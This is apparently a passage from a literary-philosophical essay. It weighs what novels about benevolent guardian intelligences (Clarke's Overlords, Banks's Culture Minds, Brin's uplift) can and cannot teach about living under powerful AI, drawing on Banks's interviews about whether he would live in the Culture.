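Both sides have a point, and which is right depends on the case. Nobody can judge from a two-line description what it is like to be cared for year after year, and readers learn something from Clarke's account of scientists quietly losing heart that the word "dependence" doesn't convey. But Karellen's wit and his kindness to Stormgren plainly affect how readers feel about his secrecy, though they have nothing to do with whether it was justified. A careful reader can check for this effect by changing the details, for example by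 imagining that Karellen is a bore, or that the Culture's ships have numbers for names and no sense of humour. If the arrangement then seems much worse, although nobody's life has changed, its appeal came from the charm.

### Three uses, in order of strength

Novels about guardians are most useful for helping readers find out what they value. Someone who says that people need only health, safety and freedom can read about Gurgeh, who has all three, and notice whether anything still seems to be missing. Either answer is equally informative. This works even though the Culture is imaginary, as long as the reader is reacting to the feature in question.

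A novel can also show that several things are logically compatible. If somebody claims that a ruler with overwhelming power must, as a matter of logic, oppress its subjects, one coherent story about a ruler that doesn't is enough to refute the claim. Banks describes rulers who could do anything they like to people but mostly leave them alone, and he gives them motives that make sense. Clarke shows that a guardian can be sincerely kind and still serve an end its charges would have rejected.

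But a story can seem coherent when it isn't. A novelist may leave out whatever would spoil the effect, and a good plot makes readers less likely to check.

In GamesRadar's *INTERVIEW Iain M Banks, Part One*, Banks says that an invention needs some internal logic and has to feel plausible, but that readers shouldn't take his faster-than-light travel seriously, because it is only there to make the story possible. The Minds' lasting good nature may be there for the same reason.

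Novels are worst at prediction. Banks told the same interviewer that it was "vanishingly unlikely" that a galactic civilisation would exist at all, let alone resemble the Culture. He saw his books as a way of addressing problems people might face if they ever had plenty of everything. Banks opens *A few notes on The Culture* with the reminder that the Culture "doesn't really exist".

All three novelists simply decide that the guardians in their stories are kind, but whether a real AI would be kind is the most important question about it. Clarke makes the Overlords gentle, Brin makes his humans decent patrons, and Banks makes the Minds fond of people. Anyone building a superintelligence would have to find out how to make it kind and how to tell whether it was, and novels about kind machines don't make them any likelier to succeed.

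The need for a plot distorts the picture in the other direction. In Time's interview *Iain Banks*, Banks agreed that advanced technology left him short of problems for his characters. He said this was one reason he set so many Culture stories on the "barbarous peripheries", or in wartime, when the technology isn't working perfectly. Readers therefore see far more of Special Circumstances than an ordinary citizen would. Boucher and McAvan base their case on this organisation, which Banks needed partly to give his plots conflict.

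Human characters must also stay interesting to human readers, which limits how far any author can let them grow. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* deliberately sets such literary constraints aside and treats everything in the books as a fact about the Culture. That approach is enjoyable, but someone who wants to learn about real guardians has to take those constraints into account.

### Would Banks have lived there?

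Banks told CNN that he would absolutely live in the Culture, which he called "my secular heaven", according to a blog post from the month of the interview, *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008). Linnie Rawlinson interviewed him around the time of the 2008 Lincoln Book Festival, according to Hachette UK's *Iain Banks video interview on CNN.com* (2008). Banks gave Time nearly the same answer and asked what there was not to like.

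An author can decide the facts of an invented world. If Banks says that nobody in the Culture is exploited, then nobody is, unless the novels contradict him. But he has no special authority on whether such a life would be good for people. He admitted as much to CNN, saying that it came down to wish fulfilment and that he hadn't surveyed humanity about its ideal societies but had thought of his own.

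Banks had also designed the Culture to suit himself, so he was likely to approve of it. The novelist Ken MacLeod, a close friend, told Liptak in *Interview with Ken MacLeod about Iain M. Banks* that when Banks needed a good society for Zakalwe to fight for, he worked out what kind he would most like to live in. Banks was 20 when he wrote the first draft of *Use of Weapons* in 1974, as he told Publishers Weekly's *The Broadest of Canvases* (2012).

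His verdict still deserves some weight, because he knew the objections better than most of his critics do. He wrote Horza's and Ziller's speeches, and he told Roberts that in *Consider Phlebas* he worked hard to make the Culture look like the bad guys at first. He had also imagined life there in detail for more than thirty years. He was therefore well placed to judge his own preferences, though he would have arrived as an adult who remembered scarcity, unlike someone born on an Orbital.

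Clarke disowned the opinions in his book, while Brin openly campaigns for uplift, so readers who defer to authors would have to draw a different kind of conclusion from each. Banks was also answering an easier question than Yudkowsky's. CNN asked him, in effect, to choose between the Culture and Britain in 2008, whereas Yudkowsky compares the Culture with an alternative that is just as rich and safe but has no Minds.
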